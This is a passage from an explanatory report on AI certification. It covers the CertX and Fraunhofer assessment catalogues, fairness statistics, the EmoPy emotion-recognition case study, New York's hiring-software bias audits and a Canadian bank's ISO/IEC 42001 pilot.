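The researchers considered several tools to help assessors track 260 means of compliance and chose Jira, which software teams use to manage tasks. Each objective is an entry with its means of compliance filed underneath, and each entry records the life-cycle phase, risk level, source documents and approval status. For a new customer, the certification body copies the whole project and adapts it to the customer's system. Jira also records who changed a requirement and when. A complete set of entries shows that somebody dealt with every item, but a reviewer still has to open the files to judge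 how well.

The team automated many of the technical tests. Its software monitors the model's code and data, and retrains and retests the model whenever either changes. It stores the results with the exact versions of the model and the data. Developers can use the software to check their work continuously, and certifiers can use it to test a client's model. It can run on the client's own computers, which helps because many companies do not want to send their data to an outside cloud service.

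Automated testing works best for reliability and parts of transparency, so the researchers started there. Human oversight is harder to automate because it depends on how people interact with the system. A test can add fog to 10,000 photographs overnight, but it cannot show whether a tired employee would overrule the software. Many of the automated tests also come from free toolboxes that companies such as IBM developed with little reference to certification, and Forster and colleagues say that their suitability for assessing compliance is "not entirely clear".

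### Why fairness came later

The table omits fairness and data privacy, which many people would expect first in an ethics scheme. Forster and colleagues planned to add them in later steps. They explain that fairness is hard to certify because the field is still evolving and has no universally accepted metrics.

Fairness is hard to turn into a criterion because measures of it can conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified, and screening software selects exactly the qualified people. The software makes no errors about either group, so it is fair by any measure that compares error rates. But the women's selection rate is only two thirds of the men's, which fails the American four-fifths rule of thumb. To satisfy that rule, the software would have to select eight unqualified women or turn away ten qualified men. A scheme owner writing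 a fairness criterion must therefore choose a measure, or let each organization seeking certification choose one and explain why.

Leaving fairness out was more honest than certifying it against a weak criterion. But it means an assessor could work through all 139 objectives for the skin-lesion classifier without having to compare its accuracy on light and dark skin, unless the objectives on data coverage happened to prompt the comparison.

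### What CertX and ZHAW have added since 2024

The research project ended in December 2024. A 2025 poster, *certAInty* (Denzel, Forster and colleagues), lists fairness and data governance among the properties that the scheme assesses and mentions a third use case, autonomous driving. But it gives no objectives for fairness, and ZHAW's summary of the finished framework names only reliability, transparency, autonomy and control, and safety. CertX may now examine bias in some form, since SGS's *Data & Artificial Intelligence* says that CertX's evaluations are aligned with several international standards documents, including ISO/IEC 24027, which deals with bias in AI systems. A buyer who cares about fairness should ask CertX which criteria it used.

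Forster and colleagues also warned that large language models would need new requirements and methods, because their behaviour depends on context and people judge their outputs subjectively. According to SGS's *CertX Selected for the EU’s EUR 7.3 Million RobustifAI Project* (2025), CertX has since become the main assessor in a three-year project with 18 partners to develop a method for designing and deploying reliable generative AI.

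CertX and its parent company have also started using AI in assessments. SGS (2026) describes a system that turns laws and standards into machine-readable requirements, matches an applicant's documents to them and identifies missing evidence. Human experts still make the final decision. SGS reports "substantial reductions in processing time" in controlled scenarios but gives no figures. Such a system could save assessors a lot of reading, though people would still have to decide what counts as fair or transparent enough.

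### Two other sets of criteria

*Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024), written at the University of Bonn, starts from values, whereas the CertX researchers started from properties they could test. It offers guidance for developers and could serve as a blueprint for certification. It covers fairness, privacy, safety and robustness, sustainability, transparency and truthfulness, and for each it recommends tools and gives examples of different levels of risk. It is broader than the CertX scheme, which has no separate area for sustainability or truthfulness.

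The catalogue sets six overall requirements above these principles, and some would be much easier for an assessor to apply than others. One is that people should know when they are dealing with a machine, which an assessor can check by using the product. Another is that designers must include "as many vantage points as possible", but no assessor could say when an applicant had included enough. Under a third, organisations must avoid working with those that help regimes violate human rights, but examining a company's AI system would not reveal its choice of customers and partners.

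Corrêa and Mönig acknowledge that "easy yes-or-no answers do not exist regarding ethics", because most dilemmas depend on a context that keeps changing. They add that developers cannot meet many of their requirements without help from policymakers. Their catalogue is most useful to a scheme owner deciding what to cover, who would then have to write the detailed criteria for a particular use.

IEEE's 2022 specification for transparency is more specific about evidence. Six of its nine goals cover things that promote transparency, and three cover things that obstruct it, such as fear of liability and the protection of trade secrets. The goals are divided into 28 requirements, 26 of them mandatory. One goal is that users should know when they are dealing with an AI system they could mistake for a person. To meet it, the applicant has to inform users, let them opt out and give them a way to challenge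 a decision. The applicant can submit a pop-up notice, an option to speak to a human operator and a description of the complaints procedure as evidence.

IEEE and CertX mean different things by transparency. IEEE's published criteria are mostly about what an organisation tells people and what they can do in response, while many of CertX's are about explaining how a model reached its output. A hospital might therefore describe its system as certified for transparency if it gave physicians excellent maps but never told patients that software had examined their photographs, or if it told every patient but had no idea how the software worked.

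Some of IEEE's requirements are poorly matched to the evidence listed for them. Under the goal on control and feedback, the applicant must avoid bias and discrimination in the system's architecture. But none of the nine kinds of evidence listed for that goal, which include consent records, opt-outs and the names of major shareholders, would reveal bias. IEEE has a separate specification for bias, which an assessor would need to add. Requirements can also conflict. An applicant must log the system's behaviour for every input and send the logs to a central server for audit. For software that sorts customers' emails, that could create a second store of private messages, which an assessor might question under IEEE's privacy criteria.

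Like its counterpart for accountability, the specification covers only the top level of the criteria. IEEE also states that the specification is "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD", which means it did not go through the consensus process used for the association's formal standards. Customers who know IEEE for those standards could easily miss the distinction.

### Should criteria target processes or outcomes?

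Denzel and colleagues complain that IEEE, the French laboratory LNE and Fraunhofer describe processes in detail but remain "rather vague" about technical tests. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards the Assessment of Trustworthy AI* that current techniques are either high-level guidelines or low-level methods that do not generalise. The underlying dispute is about what criteria should target. A process criterion requires the applicant to do something, such as analyse errors or name a responsible person, while an outcome criterion requires the system to achieve a result, such as similar error rates for different groups of people.

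Process criteria are easier to audit. An assessor can ask any applicant for an error analysis, whether the system sorts emails or reads X-rays, and check that it exists. Most of the examples Schabus gave from the 43 Vienna criteria are process criteria. They also work where experts have not agreed on a metric, because the applicant can record which measure of fairness it chose and why, and the assessor can challenge the reasons. Process criteria can also apply before a system exists. *Continuous Assessment Driven Requirements Elicitation For Trustworthy AI Systems* (2025), a ZHAW paper, warns that evaluations carried out only after development may overlook issues that developers should have addressed earlier. Its method sorts ethical concerns by whether they matter now, will matter later or are irrelevant. The researchers used it to turn an EU ethics checklist into design requirements for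 software that helps manage a railway.

A test result describes one version of a model on one set of data, but a team with good habits for finding errors can apply those habits to the next version too.

However, an applicant can follow every step and still produce a harmful system. For example, an applicant with the construction-site model could satisfy the first objective by choosing precision as its metric, writing down a target and giving a plausible reason, even though the model missed four cranes in ten.

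Supporters of outcome criteria can reply that a system's results affect the people who live with it, whatever its paperwork looks like. A worker on that site needs the software to detect the crane. Outcome criteria also make products comparable and are harder to satisfy with well-written documents. They leave developers free to find better methods. Unlike a rule requiring a particular dataset, a limit on the difference in error rates would still make sense when better data arrived.

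But outcome criteria need data that applicants often lack. Suppose an email classifier misdirects 10% of messages from native speakers of German and 15% of those from people who learned German later. With 200 emails from each group, the expected gap of five points is only about one and a half standard errors, so chance could easily produce it. With 1,000 from each group, it is more than three standard errors, which would be convincing. The company would also have to know which customers were native speakers, and an energy supplier has no ordinary reason to record that. Somebody must also set the threshold. The CertX researchers chose the models, data and tests themselves, and still had to pick their one numerical target arbitrarily.

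Most schemes mix the two types. TÜV AUSTRIA (2025), for example, announced an audit catalogue that combines secure software development, requirements for how well a system functions, and guidelines on ethics and data protection. How a scheme connects the two types matters more, and the second CertX reliability objective suggests a good way. The applicant must define target ranges for its own application, which is a process criterion, and the assessor can then test the system against them. The applicant still has an incentive to choose an easy target, so the assessor must be willing to reject one. It would help if certificates also stated the target and the result. A building firm could then see that a model finds 59% of mobile cranes and decide whether that is good enough for its site.

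## What evidence assessors use and what it can show

An assessor can read documents, interview staff, inspect code and data, run technical tests, or study records of how a system has performed in use. These methods can show different things. If a supplier claims that its recruitment software treats men and women alike, a design document can show that the supplier intended this, and a test can show whether the software did so on one set of applications. Only an employer's records can show what happened to the people who applied to that employer.

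### Documents and interviews

Much of the evidence in ethics certification consists of documents, such as the 150-page Vienna file. They can establish who made a decision, when and why. Minutes dated before a launch, for example, can show that a team discussed false alarms while it could still change the design. An applicant can also hand over documents without revealing source code or customers' data.

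The applicant usually writes and selects the documents, as in Vienna, and a description that was accurate when written may be wrong a few months later. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) therefore separate reading the evidence from verifying it in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. They work for BABL AI, an American audit firm, and borrow their procedure from financial auditing. The auditor first reads the company's documents and forms a preliminary opinion on each criterion, then checks whether the evidence is true, for instance by examining official communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation. Repeating a calculation can expose an invented figure, but it won't reveal that a dataset leaves out half the people it should cover, because the same data will give the same result.

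Interviews can show how people work where a procedure gives no guidance or nobody follows it. Under the criteria that Lam and colleagues wrote for hiring software, the company must name someone who is accountable for bias and has real influence over changes to the product. An organisation chart gives that person's title, but asking when she last delayed a release would tell an assessor more about her influence. Interviewees can mislead an assessor even without lying, because they forget, prepare their answers, and speak more carefully when a manager is in the room. An assessor needs time with the staff and some freedom to choose whom to interview, including people who use the software every day.

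### Code, data and technical tests

A reviewer of conventional software can read the code and find the rule that rejected an applicant. Machine learning code shows how developers trained the model, but the model's behaviour depends on what it learned from the data. The ordinary code around the model is still worth reviewing, since it may crop a photograph, replace a missing value with zero, or set the score below which an applicant is rejected. A reviewer can find mistakes in it that no document mentions because nobody knew about them. To do this, the reviewer needs access to the source code and some proof that customers are running the same version.

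Inspecting the training data can show which groups are missing from it and who labelled the examples, but not how the finished model treats those groups. A model may do well on a group with few examples or badly on one with many, so a gap in the data is a reason to test the model on that group. Developers are often reluctant to open their data to outsiders because it contains personal information or took years to collect.

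A technical test shows what the system does with particular inputs. The tester only needs to submit inputs and see outputs, which is called black-box access. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of New York's audits of hiring software, recommends more access where feasible, so that auditors could inspect a system's architecture or test its parts separately. They might do this through a remote interface that lets them run any test without seeing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Even with full access, the tester has to choose the right inputs and measures. CertX's technical tests, for example, included a target for false alarms but none for missed vehicles.

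People in the field disagree about who should run the tests. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, hold that independent tests give more assurance than the developer's own reports. Lam and colleagues prefer auditors to verify tests the company has run. They argue that auditors who do the testing may lack the distance to judge how rigorous it was, and that verification costs less when a company already has an internal audit team. They concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. Their worry about distance is reasonable, but a second reviewer could deal with it, as IEEE's certifier is meant to do. Verification has a worse problem because an auditor cannot verify a test the company never thought to run.

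### Records from use

Logs, complaints, staff corrections and actual selection rates come closest to showing how a system affects people. For instance, they can show that employees accept every suggestion the software makes, despite instructions in the manual to use their judgement.

No monitoring records exist before a system launches. Poretschkin and colleagues allow a positive assessment at that stage, based mostly on whether the planned monitoring would be sufficient. They say a later assessor should check whether anyone is carrying it out.

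Records contain only what somebody chose to log. An employer that uses hiring software, for example, can find out how well the people it hired are doing, but it rarely learns how the people the software rejected would have done. A short list of complaints may mean that the system works well, or that applicants don't know software was involved. Records are also often the hardest evidence for assessors to get, because they contain personal data and usually belong to the developer's customers, not to the developer applying for the certificate.

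### How an assurance case ties evidence to a claim

An argument must connect the evidence to what the applicant claims. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and rail have long set out such arguments in safety cases. Assurance cases, such as IEEE's Case for Ethics, extend the method beyond safety.

Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, build part of an assurance case for explanations of an AI system's decisions. They start from a harm and work towards the evidence:

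1. **Loss:** users cannot get an understandable explanation of a decision.
2. **Hazard:** the system gives a wrong explanation.
3. **Possible causes:** the developers chose the wrong explanation method or settings, used unsuitable data, or failed to document the method.
4. **Requirements:** the system must display its explanations, along with a measure of their faithfulness, meaning whether the inputs they present as important really affected the decision. The data used to measure faithfulness must resemble the data the system will meet in use, and the developers must document their methods.
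5. **Checks:** a demonstration for the display and the documents, a calculation for faithfulness, and a black-box test for the data.

This structure helps an assessor see which conclusions depend on which evidence. If a supplier measured faithfulness on applications for office jobs and a hospital wants to shortlist nurses, the calculation may be correct, but it doesn't support a claim about the hospital. The literature that Zhou and Chen review calls such gaps "assurance weakeners", a term that also covers faulty reasoning, such as "Nobody has complained, so the explanations must be right."

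The requirements for this hazard also have a gap, because the system must display how faithful its explanations are but doesn't have to meet a minimum. It could comply by displaying a low score. Zhou and Chen treat low faithfulness as a separate hazard, which they address by regenerating the explanation if users are not satisfied. But a user who trusted a wrong explanation would have no reason to be dissatisfied. An assessor therefore has to question the links in an assurance case as well as check that every claim has evidence.

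### The Fraunhofer catalogue

Poretschkin and colleagues wrote the most detailed public guide to building such a case for AI. They work mostly at the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems in Germany, and their AI Assessment Catalog first appeared in German in 2021. Developers can use it to prepare their documentation and assessors can use it to plan an examination. It works as follows:

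1. The applicant describes the system, its purpose and its boundary with any larger system around it.
2. For each of six risk dimensions, the applicant or assessor rates the damage that a failure could cause as low, medium or high. A dimension with a low rating needs no further work.
3. For every other dimension, they analyse the specific risks, set objectives and turn these into criteria, with numerical targets where possible.
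4. The applicant lists the measures it took, grouped by whether they concern the data, the AI component, the software around it or its operation. Each measure needs documentation, a test report, a description of a process, or a combination of these.
5. The assessor judges whether the measures satisfy the criteria, first within each dimension and then across all of them.

Reliability can never receive a low rating. Poretschkin and colleagues reason that if a system's errors did not matter at all, a program that produced random outputs could replace it.

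The catalogue has no universal pass marks, because a threshold that suits one application may be too strict or too lax for another. Poretschkin and colleagues illustrate this with machine translation, where the BLEU score measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. A German standardisation roadmap gives the example of a minimum score of 35 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters. Applicants must propose and justify their own targets.

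An assessor may still pass a system that misses a criterion if the gap is small and the applicant can plausibly show that a trade-off makes it unavoidable, such as when publishing more about a model would help attackers. This is sensible, but it could let a persuasive applicant excuse a fault that more work could have fixed.

*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) calls the catalogue the most comprehensive guideline for trustworthy AI, but says it may be cumbersome. For instance, a developer who wants to find all its recommendations on data has to look through all six dimensions.

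### An attempt to certify an emotion-recognition model

In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tried the catalogue on *RIOT*, an art installation by Karen Palmer. A viewer stands in front of a film about a dangerous riot while a webcam captures her face. Software from EmoPy, an open-source project for recognising emotions in faces, classifies her expression, and the result determines how the film continues.

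Three researchers in Graz chose EmoPy because its code was public, its documentation looked good and it had a real use. Emotion recognition, which EmoPy performs, can also count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Nobody had applied for a certificate, and EmoPy's developers had stopped working on it years earlier.

Autischer and colleagues limited the assessment to the part of the installation that receives an image of a face and returns an emotion. They could not find out exactly which model it used, so they assumed it was EmoPy's unaltered standard neural network and that it distinguished anger, fear, calm and surprise. They collected code repositories, articles, videos and a TED talk as documentation. The lead developer answered questions, but some details had become less clear with time.

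They then rated all six dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Unjustified disadvantages for individuals or groups | Medium | Not certifiable without significant improvements |
| Autonomy and control | How people and the system share decisions, and whether users can intervene | Medium | Not examined |
| Transparency | Whether users and experts can understand and reproduce results | Low | No detailed examination needed |
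| Reliability | Accuracy, robustness and estimates of uncertainty | Medium | Certifiable after better testing and documentation |
| Safety and security | Accidents, attacks and manipulation | Low | No detailed examination needed |
| Data protection | Personal data and trade secrets | Medium | Not examined |

The catalogue requires a detailed examination of all four dimensions rated medium. Autischer and colleagues examined only two to keep the work manageable, so the system could not have earned full certification even if it had passed both.

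On reliability, the assessors judged that the model performed well enough for its limited purpose, but its documentation was incomplete and it lacked robustness testing. They relied on results published by EmoPy's developers, which compared the model's predictions with the correct labels. These results were the best available evidence, but they came from a slightly different model, trained only on the original images, whereas the final model was also trained on altered copies.

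The documents contained no clear definition of fairness, no list of groups that the model might disadvantage and no measure for comparing them. *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025), a shorter account, reports that the researchers therefore did not calculate any fairness metric. The negative result means that nobody had produced the evidence to rule out that EmoPy treated some faces worse than others. A certification body should make clear in its report whether a failure reflects missing evidence or actual discrimination, because a buyer who reads only "failed on fairness" will probably assume that the assessor found discrimination.

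In an ordinary assessment, the applicant would have run the missing tests and returned. Autischer and colleagues had no development team, so they could only decide whether the system was certifiable as it stood. They also found the catalogue slow to work through, with some questions that nearly repeated others and little guidance on how to answer them. They found its early steps, which give an overview of the system and its life cycle, especially useful.

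### Why the catalogue never looks directly at code

EmoPy's code was public, and the researchers studied it while preparing, but no step in the catalogue calls for examining code. Autischer and colleagues conclude that a project with code but no documentation would be nearly impossible to assess with the catalogue.

Poretschkin and colleagues deliberately left out code quality because they wanted to cover risks specific to AI and supplement existing standards for ordinary software. Their approach has to work for many kinds of model, from decision trees to neural networks, and an assessor can tell little from a neural network's code about what it has learned. Documentation also has a practical advantage because companies can show it to an assessor without giving away proprietary software.

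An assessor who relies on the developer's documents and reports, as the catalogue permits, may never discover that the software doesn't match them, because the assessor has no independent way to check. For example, if a programming error cut off the lower part of every face before the image reached the model, the description of the model would still be correct. A good test might reveal the fault as poor accuracy. The catalogue does require test reports for some measures, and assessors may also run their own tests.

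### What the 2026 follow-up changed

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, January 2026), the researchers took on the developers' role. They rebuilt EmoPy's model from its published description, tested it, improved it and assessed it again on the same two dimensions.

They treat the rebuilt model as equivalent to the original, which is open to question. They say it has about 1,700 trainable parameters, compared with 15,640 in their earlier paper, and do not explain the difference. Some faults found in the rebuilt model may not have been in the original.

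| Measure | Rebuilt model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 68% (target: 60%) |
| Average confidence | About 27% | 79% |
| Accuracy by gender | Not measured | Women 70%, men 66% |
| Accuracy by race | Not measured | White nearly 70%, Asian 67%, African American 62% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | Not measured | 46% |
| Accuracy on blurred images | Not reported | 55% |

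The main finding was that the rebuilt model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, averaged about 27%, although it was right more than half the time. A model that could not tell the four emotions apart would give each of them 25%. Autischer and colleagues conclude that the rebuilt model's accuracy had hidden a serious reliability problem, which they found only by running the model.

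The discovery is a good argument for technical testing, but it doesn't show that the model's answers were worse than the accuracy suggested. With 27% confidence and 54% accuracy, the model was underconfident. The training method may be part of the cause, since it rewarded the relative pattern of the model's outputs regardless of their size, and confidence scores normally depend on that size.

The researchers improved the model by using a much larger network, adding a third set of photographs and training the model on images altered to imitate poor lighting, head coverings and stray hair. They also labelled the faces by gender, race and age, with help from FairFace software, to compare groups for the first time. They concluded that the new model satisfied the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness.

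Their experience shows that developers can use the catalogue as a to-do list. To answer the questions about fairness, they had to find data they would otherwise have lacked, and they built up documentation as they went. Their evidence for the final verdict is weaker. They set the 60% target themselves, and they count the rise in confidence as an improvement. But the new model's confidence is 79% and its accuracy only 68%, so it is now overconfident, which is usually more dangerous than being underconfident. A better criterion would require confidence to match accuracy.

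The fairness verdict is also generous. Accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower for people aged 70 or over than for younger people, yet Autischer and colleagues describe the gaps as acceptable "across all tested categories". They acknowledge the lower accuracy and explain that they could not find more photographs of older people, who are not the installation's main audience. The gap may be acceptable for an art exhibition, and they say other uses would require a solution before certification. An independent assessor might at least have insisted that any certificate mention the gap. The researchers note that independent certification would have provided further validation, and that passing the catalogue does not establish compliance with the AI Act.

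### A fairness test with numbers

Percentages for different groups mean little without the number of people in each group. If hiring software selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio of the two rates is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80, which just satisfies the American four-fifths rule of thumb. The gap is 6 percentage points.

To find out how much of that gap could be due to chance, an assessor can calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For two groups of *n* people with selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual approximation is:

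(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

With 200 people in each group, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.21/200 + 0.1824/200), or about 8.7 percentage points. With 2,000 in each group, it shrinks to about 2.7 points. Applying the same approach to the logarithm of the ratio gives an interval for the ratio.

| | 200 people per group | 2,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
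| People selected | 60 men, 48 women | 600 men, 480 women |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 95% interval for the gap | −2.7 to 14.7 points | 3.3 to 8.7 points |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.58 to 1.11 | 0.72 to 0.89 |

With 200 people per group, the interval for the gap includes zero, so the data do not establish a difference between men and women. They do not rule one out either, since they are also compatible with a gap of almost 15 points. The four-fifths result is also fragile, because selecting one fewer woman would have lowered the ratio to 0.78, below the 0.80 threshold. The assessor should report the result as inconclusive and request more data.

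With 2,000 applicants per group, the interval for the difference in selection rates excludes zero, so the assessor may conclude that the software very probably selects men at a higher rate. But the interval for the ratio runs from 0.72 to 0.89, so even with 4,000 applicants the assessor cannot tell whether the true ratio is above or below four fifths. The calculation also doesn't show why the rates differ. The assessor would have to find out whether the men were better qualified and whether the measure of qualification was fair.

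With a very large sample, by contrast, assessors may mistake a statistically significant gap for an important one. With 20,000 people per group, a gap between 30% and 29% would be statistically significant, although the ratio would be 0.97 and few people would consider the difference important. An assessor should therefore report the size of a gap together with its uncertainty.

### New York's bias audits

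New York City requires a calculation of this kind. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows employers to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit within the past year. Auditors calculate the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of these, then divide each rate by the highest one to get an "impact ratio". For software that gives scores, they replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

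Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a summary but does not require them to reach any particular ratio. An employer could report a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although other laws against discrimination apply.

Lam and colleagues, who conduct these audits, consider the calculation insufficient. They add criteria on who in the company is accountable for bias and whether the company has assessed the risks. When an audit compares selection rates, they also require a test of statistical significance and an explanation of what counts as selection, because counting interviews can give a quite different rate from counting job offers. The additional evidence can change the calculation. If the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor should ask whether the measure accounts for page position. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that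 their firm has a business interest in audits being widely adopted.

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports, and published their data. The audits show how a required calculation can be correct and still reveal little.

The data in an audit may not come from the employer that publishes it. Auditors may combine records from several employers that use the same tool, so the audit on a company's website may include few or none of its own applicants. If too few records exist, auditors may use test data instead. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used random numbers as the applicants' scores. Random scores tend to produce similar results for every group, however the software scores real applicants.

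The median may also be the wrong cutoff. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio that matters to the applicants is 0.33.

Missing demographic information causes the most trouble. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and auditors left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the software selected *s*, and the group of *x* further applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). For example, if the software selected 24 of 100 known women and the sex of 50 other applicants was unknown, the rate for women could be as low as 16% or as high as 49%. If the rate for men was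 30%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.64.

Applying this method to the published audits shows that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues point out that this is a worst case, because it assigns all the unknown applicants to one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Even without adjustment, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8.

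Some auditors still drew firm conclusions. One declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

The city did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller also found inadequate reviews of the bias audits, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an article for DCI Consulting, which conducts such audits. The city's enforcement agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

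## What assessors and assessed organisations learn in a first evaluation

In 2023 a Canadian bank went through two assessments, one of how it manages AI and one of a single AI system. The Standards Council of Canada, the country's accreditation body, arranged them as a pilot so that it would be ready to accredit certification bodies for ISO/IEC 42001 as soon as the standard appeared. Nobody yet knew how assessors and companies would cope with the requirements. The council's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024) records what each participant found difficult.

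The bank was Alberta-based ATB Financial, which has more than 5,000 employees and nearly 800,000 customers. The accounting firm EY acted as the certification body for the first assessment. The Responsible AI Institute (RAI Institute) carried out the second under its own scheme.

| | Assessment of the organisation | Assessment of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | EY | RAI Institute, with Fairly AI as testing partner |
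| Object | How ATB manages its AI | A recommender system |
| Criteria | A draft of ISO/IEC 42001 | The institute's scheme, about 100 questions |
| Result | A comparison of ATB's practices with the draft | A provisional certificate |

The council combined the two because concern was growing about both how organisations manage AI and whether individual systems are reliable. It compares this to medical devices, where confidence in a device also depends on the organisation behind it.

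### The recommender system

ATB's system, Next Best Conversation, suggests to employees what they might discuss with a customer. The RAI Institute first adapted its scheme to this use, drawing on ATB's documents, research into possible impacts and advice from specialists. ATB then answered the adapted questions and sent evidence. The institute's staff asked for more documents or explanations when needed, and Fairly AI helped to evaluate controls that required extra expertise. After a final deadline for documents, the institute scored the answers. The institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI* reports the provisional certificate but does not give the scores or explain why it was provisional.

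ATB chose this system because it affects customers directly and could raise ethical and reputational problems. Yet the assessment treated it as a "low-risk, low agency AI system" and adjusted the required scores to match. Both descriptions can be right if employees use their own judgement about the system's suggestions. If they follow nearly all of them, the system has more influence over customers than the rating implies. An assessor could check this by comparing the suggestions with what employees then discussed.

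### Why the better score proves little

The council also wanted to see whether working to the standard improves the way a company handles risk. As a measure it used the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which scores an algorithm on its intended use, its risks and the safeguards around it. The test had four steps:

1. ATB completed the impact assessment.
2. EY turned the draft standard into specific controls and types of evidence, and compared them with what the bank already did.
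3. ATB improved its practices and completed the assessment against the draft.
4. ATB repeated the impact assessment, which gave a second score to set against the first.

ATB's risk mitigation score went up. The Standards Council of Canada does not say by how much, but offers a report with the detailed results on request. The Council describes the finding as a "potential link" between certification and better handling of risk.

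The council had no comparable unassessed organisation to measure ATB against, so it could not tell how much ATB would have improved anyway. Suppose ATB's score rose from 50 to 65 out of 100, while a similar unassessed bank went from 50 to 60 over the same months. The second bank's ten-point gain must have had other causes, such as new guidance from regulators. If those causes affected ATB equally, the assessment would account for only five of ATB's fifteen points.

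ATB had other reasons to improve. It says its governance process is constantly improving, and the Responsible AI Institute was assessing its recommender in the same pilot. ATB also answered the questions itself both times, so it may have understood them better on the second attempt. Because safeguards earn credit in the impact assessment, a company that has just documented its safeguards for an assessor will tend to do better, whether or not its customers are better off.

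Even a control group would not have separated the effect of the standard from that of EY's help, because EY also identified controls suited to banking that would guide ATB towards compliance. The council points out that a certification body would normally only assess. Separating assessment from help matters for both independence and measurement. In a stronger trial, researchers might recruit twenty companies, randomly choose ten to assess first, and have outsiders score all twenty before the other ten begin.

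The council hopes to reuse the before-and-after design for other standards. ATB liked the impact assessment enough to make it a required practice, a change that is easier to attribute to the pilot than other effects.

### What EY found

EY had trouble with the wording of the draft, where even basic terms such as "organization" and "bias" led to discussions about what they meant and where they applied. A statistician may use "bias" for any systematic error in an estimate, while a compliance officer may use it only for unfair treatment of a group. An assessor would ask for different evidence depending on which meaning the standard intended. The Canadian committee passed EY's comments to the international drafters, but the final text did not incorporate them. The council expects training and a separate standard on AI terminology to help.

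EY and ATB both found it hardest to establish whether the bank's list of AI models was complete. Models can be used by teams that nobody thinks of as working on AI, or be part of open-source software, vendors' products, or the large systems that companies use for accounting and purchasing. Managers cannot supervise a model they don't know about, and an assessor who samples from the list will not examine any model missing from it.

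An assessor could estimate how many models are missing from the bank's list by making a second list from another source, such as purchasing records. Suppose the bank lists 80 models, and the assessor's search finds 30, of which 24 are on the bank's list. If the search was equally likely to find listed and unlisted models, the bank's list covers about 24/30, or 80%, of the total, which would be about 100 models. The true total may well be higher, because a model the bank overlooked, such as one an employee downloaded for free, is probably harder for the assessor to find too.

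EY also had to add detail to the draft's guidance before ATB could tell what evidence would demonstrate a control. It was unclear how to judge an organisation that manages its older models well but has only begun to deal with generative AI, since a single pass or fail would hide either the weakness or the years of good work. Accounting firms' professional codes of conduct may also make it harder for them to carry out ISO assessments.

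### What the scheme owner changed

The Responsible AI Institute removed or changed about 5 of its roughly 100 questions. This is limited evidence that the rest work well, because one low-risk system in a heavily regulated industry could not test every question rigorously. Some requirements did not apply to a recommender, so the institute needed a way to leave them out. It also had to work out what range of performance would be acceptable for each type of system.

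The institute had a testing partner but no formal auditor, and relied on what its own staff and advisers knew. The Standards Council of Canada concludes that trained assessors could improve the process next time. It also wants clearer guidance on how to identify the object of conformity, since the "AI" being assessed may change afterwards.

During the pilot, the RAI Institute could not coach ATB, which the council says made the exercise more realistic. But the institute reports that ATB was already a member and had built its responsible AI practice with the institute's support. The institute therefore tested its scheme on a bank that already had a good idea of what the institute considered good practice.

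### What the bank struggled with

ATB could not always tell which of the listed evidence was compulsory. If a standard includes a policy, a training record and a risk register under one requirement, a cautious company will produce all three, while a confident one may produce only the policy. The cautious company uses more staff time to get a certificate that looks the same.

ATB's biggest problem at project level was a shortage of staff time. With enough time, the bank could have trained everyone taking part and written handbooks, but its employees had other work. Many of the controls also involved several teams, and each team had to understand the requirements and why they mattered before it could help.

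Vendors were harder to deal with than colleagues because a bank can instruct its own staff to document a model but has to reach an agreement with a vendor, who may not like the standard's controls. ATB already had policies for managing the risk of vendors' models but still found it hard to ensure that vendors developed their models responsibly.

The bank also struggled to distinguish requirements for the organisation from requirements for the system, although it saw chances to satisfy several with the same work. It found that some of what it needed was already in place, such as a feedback channel that employees could use to raise concerns about AI.

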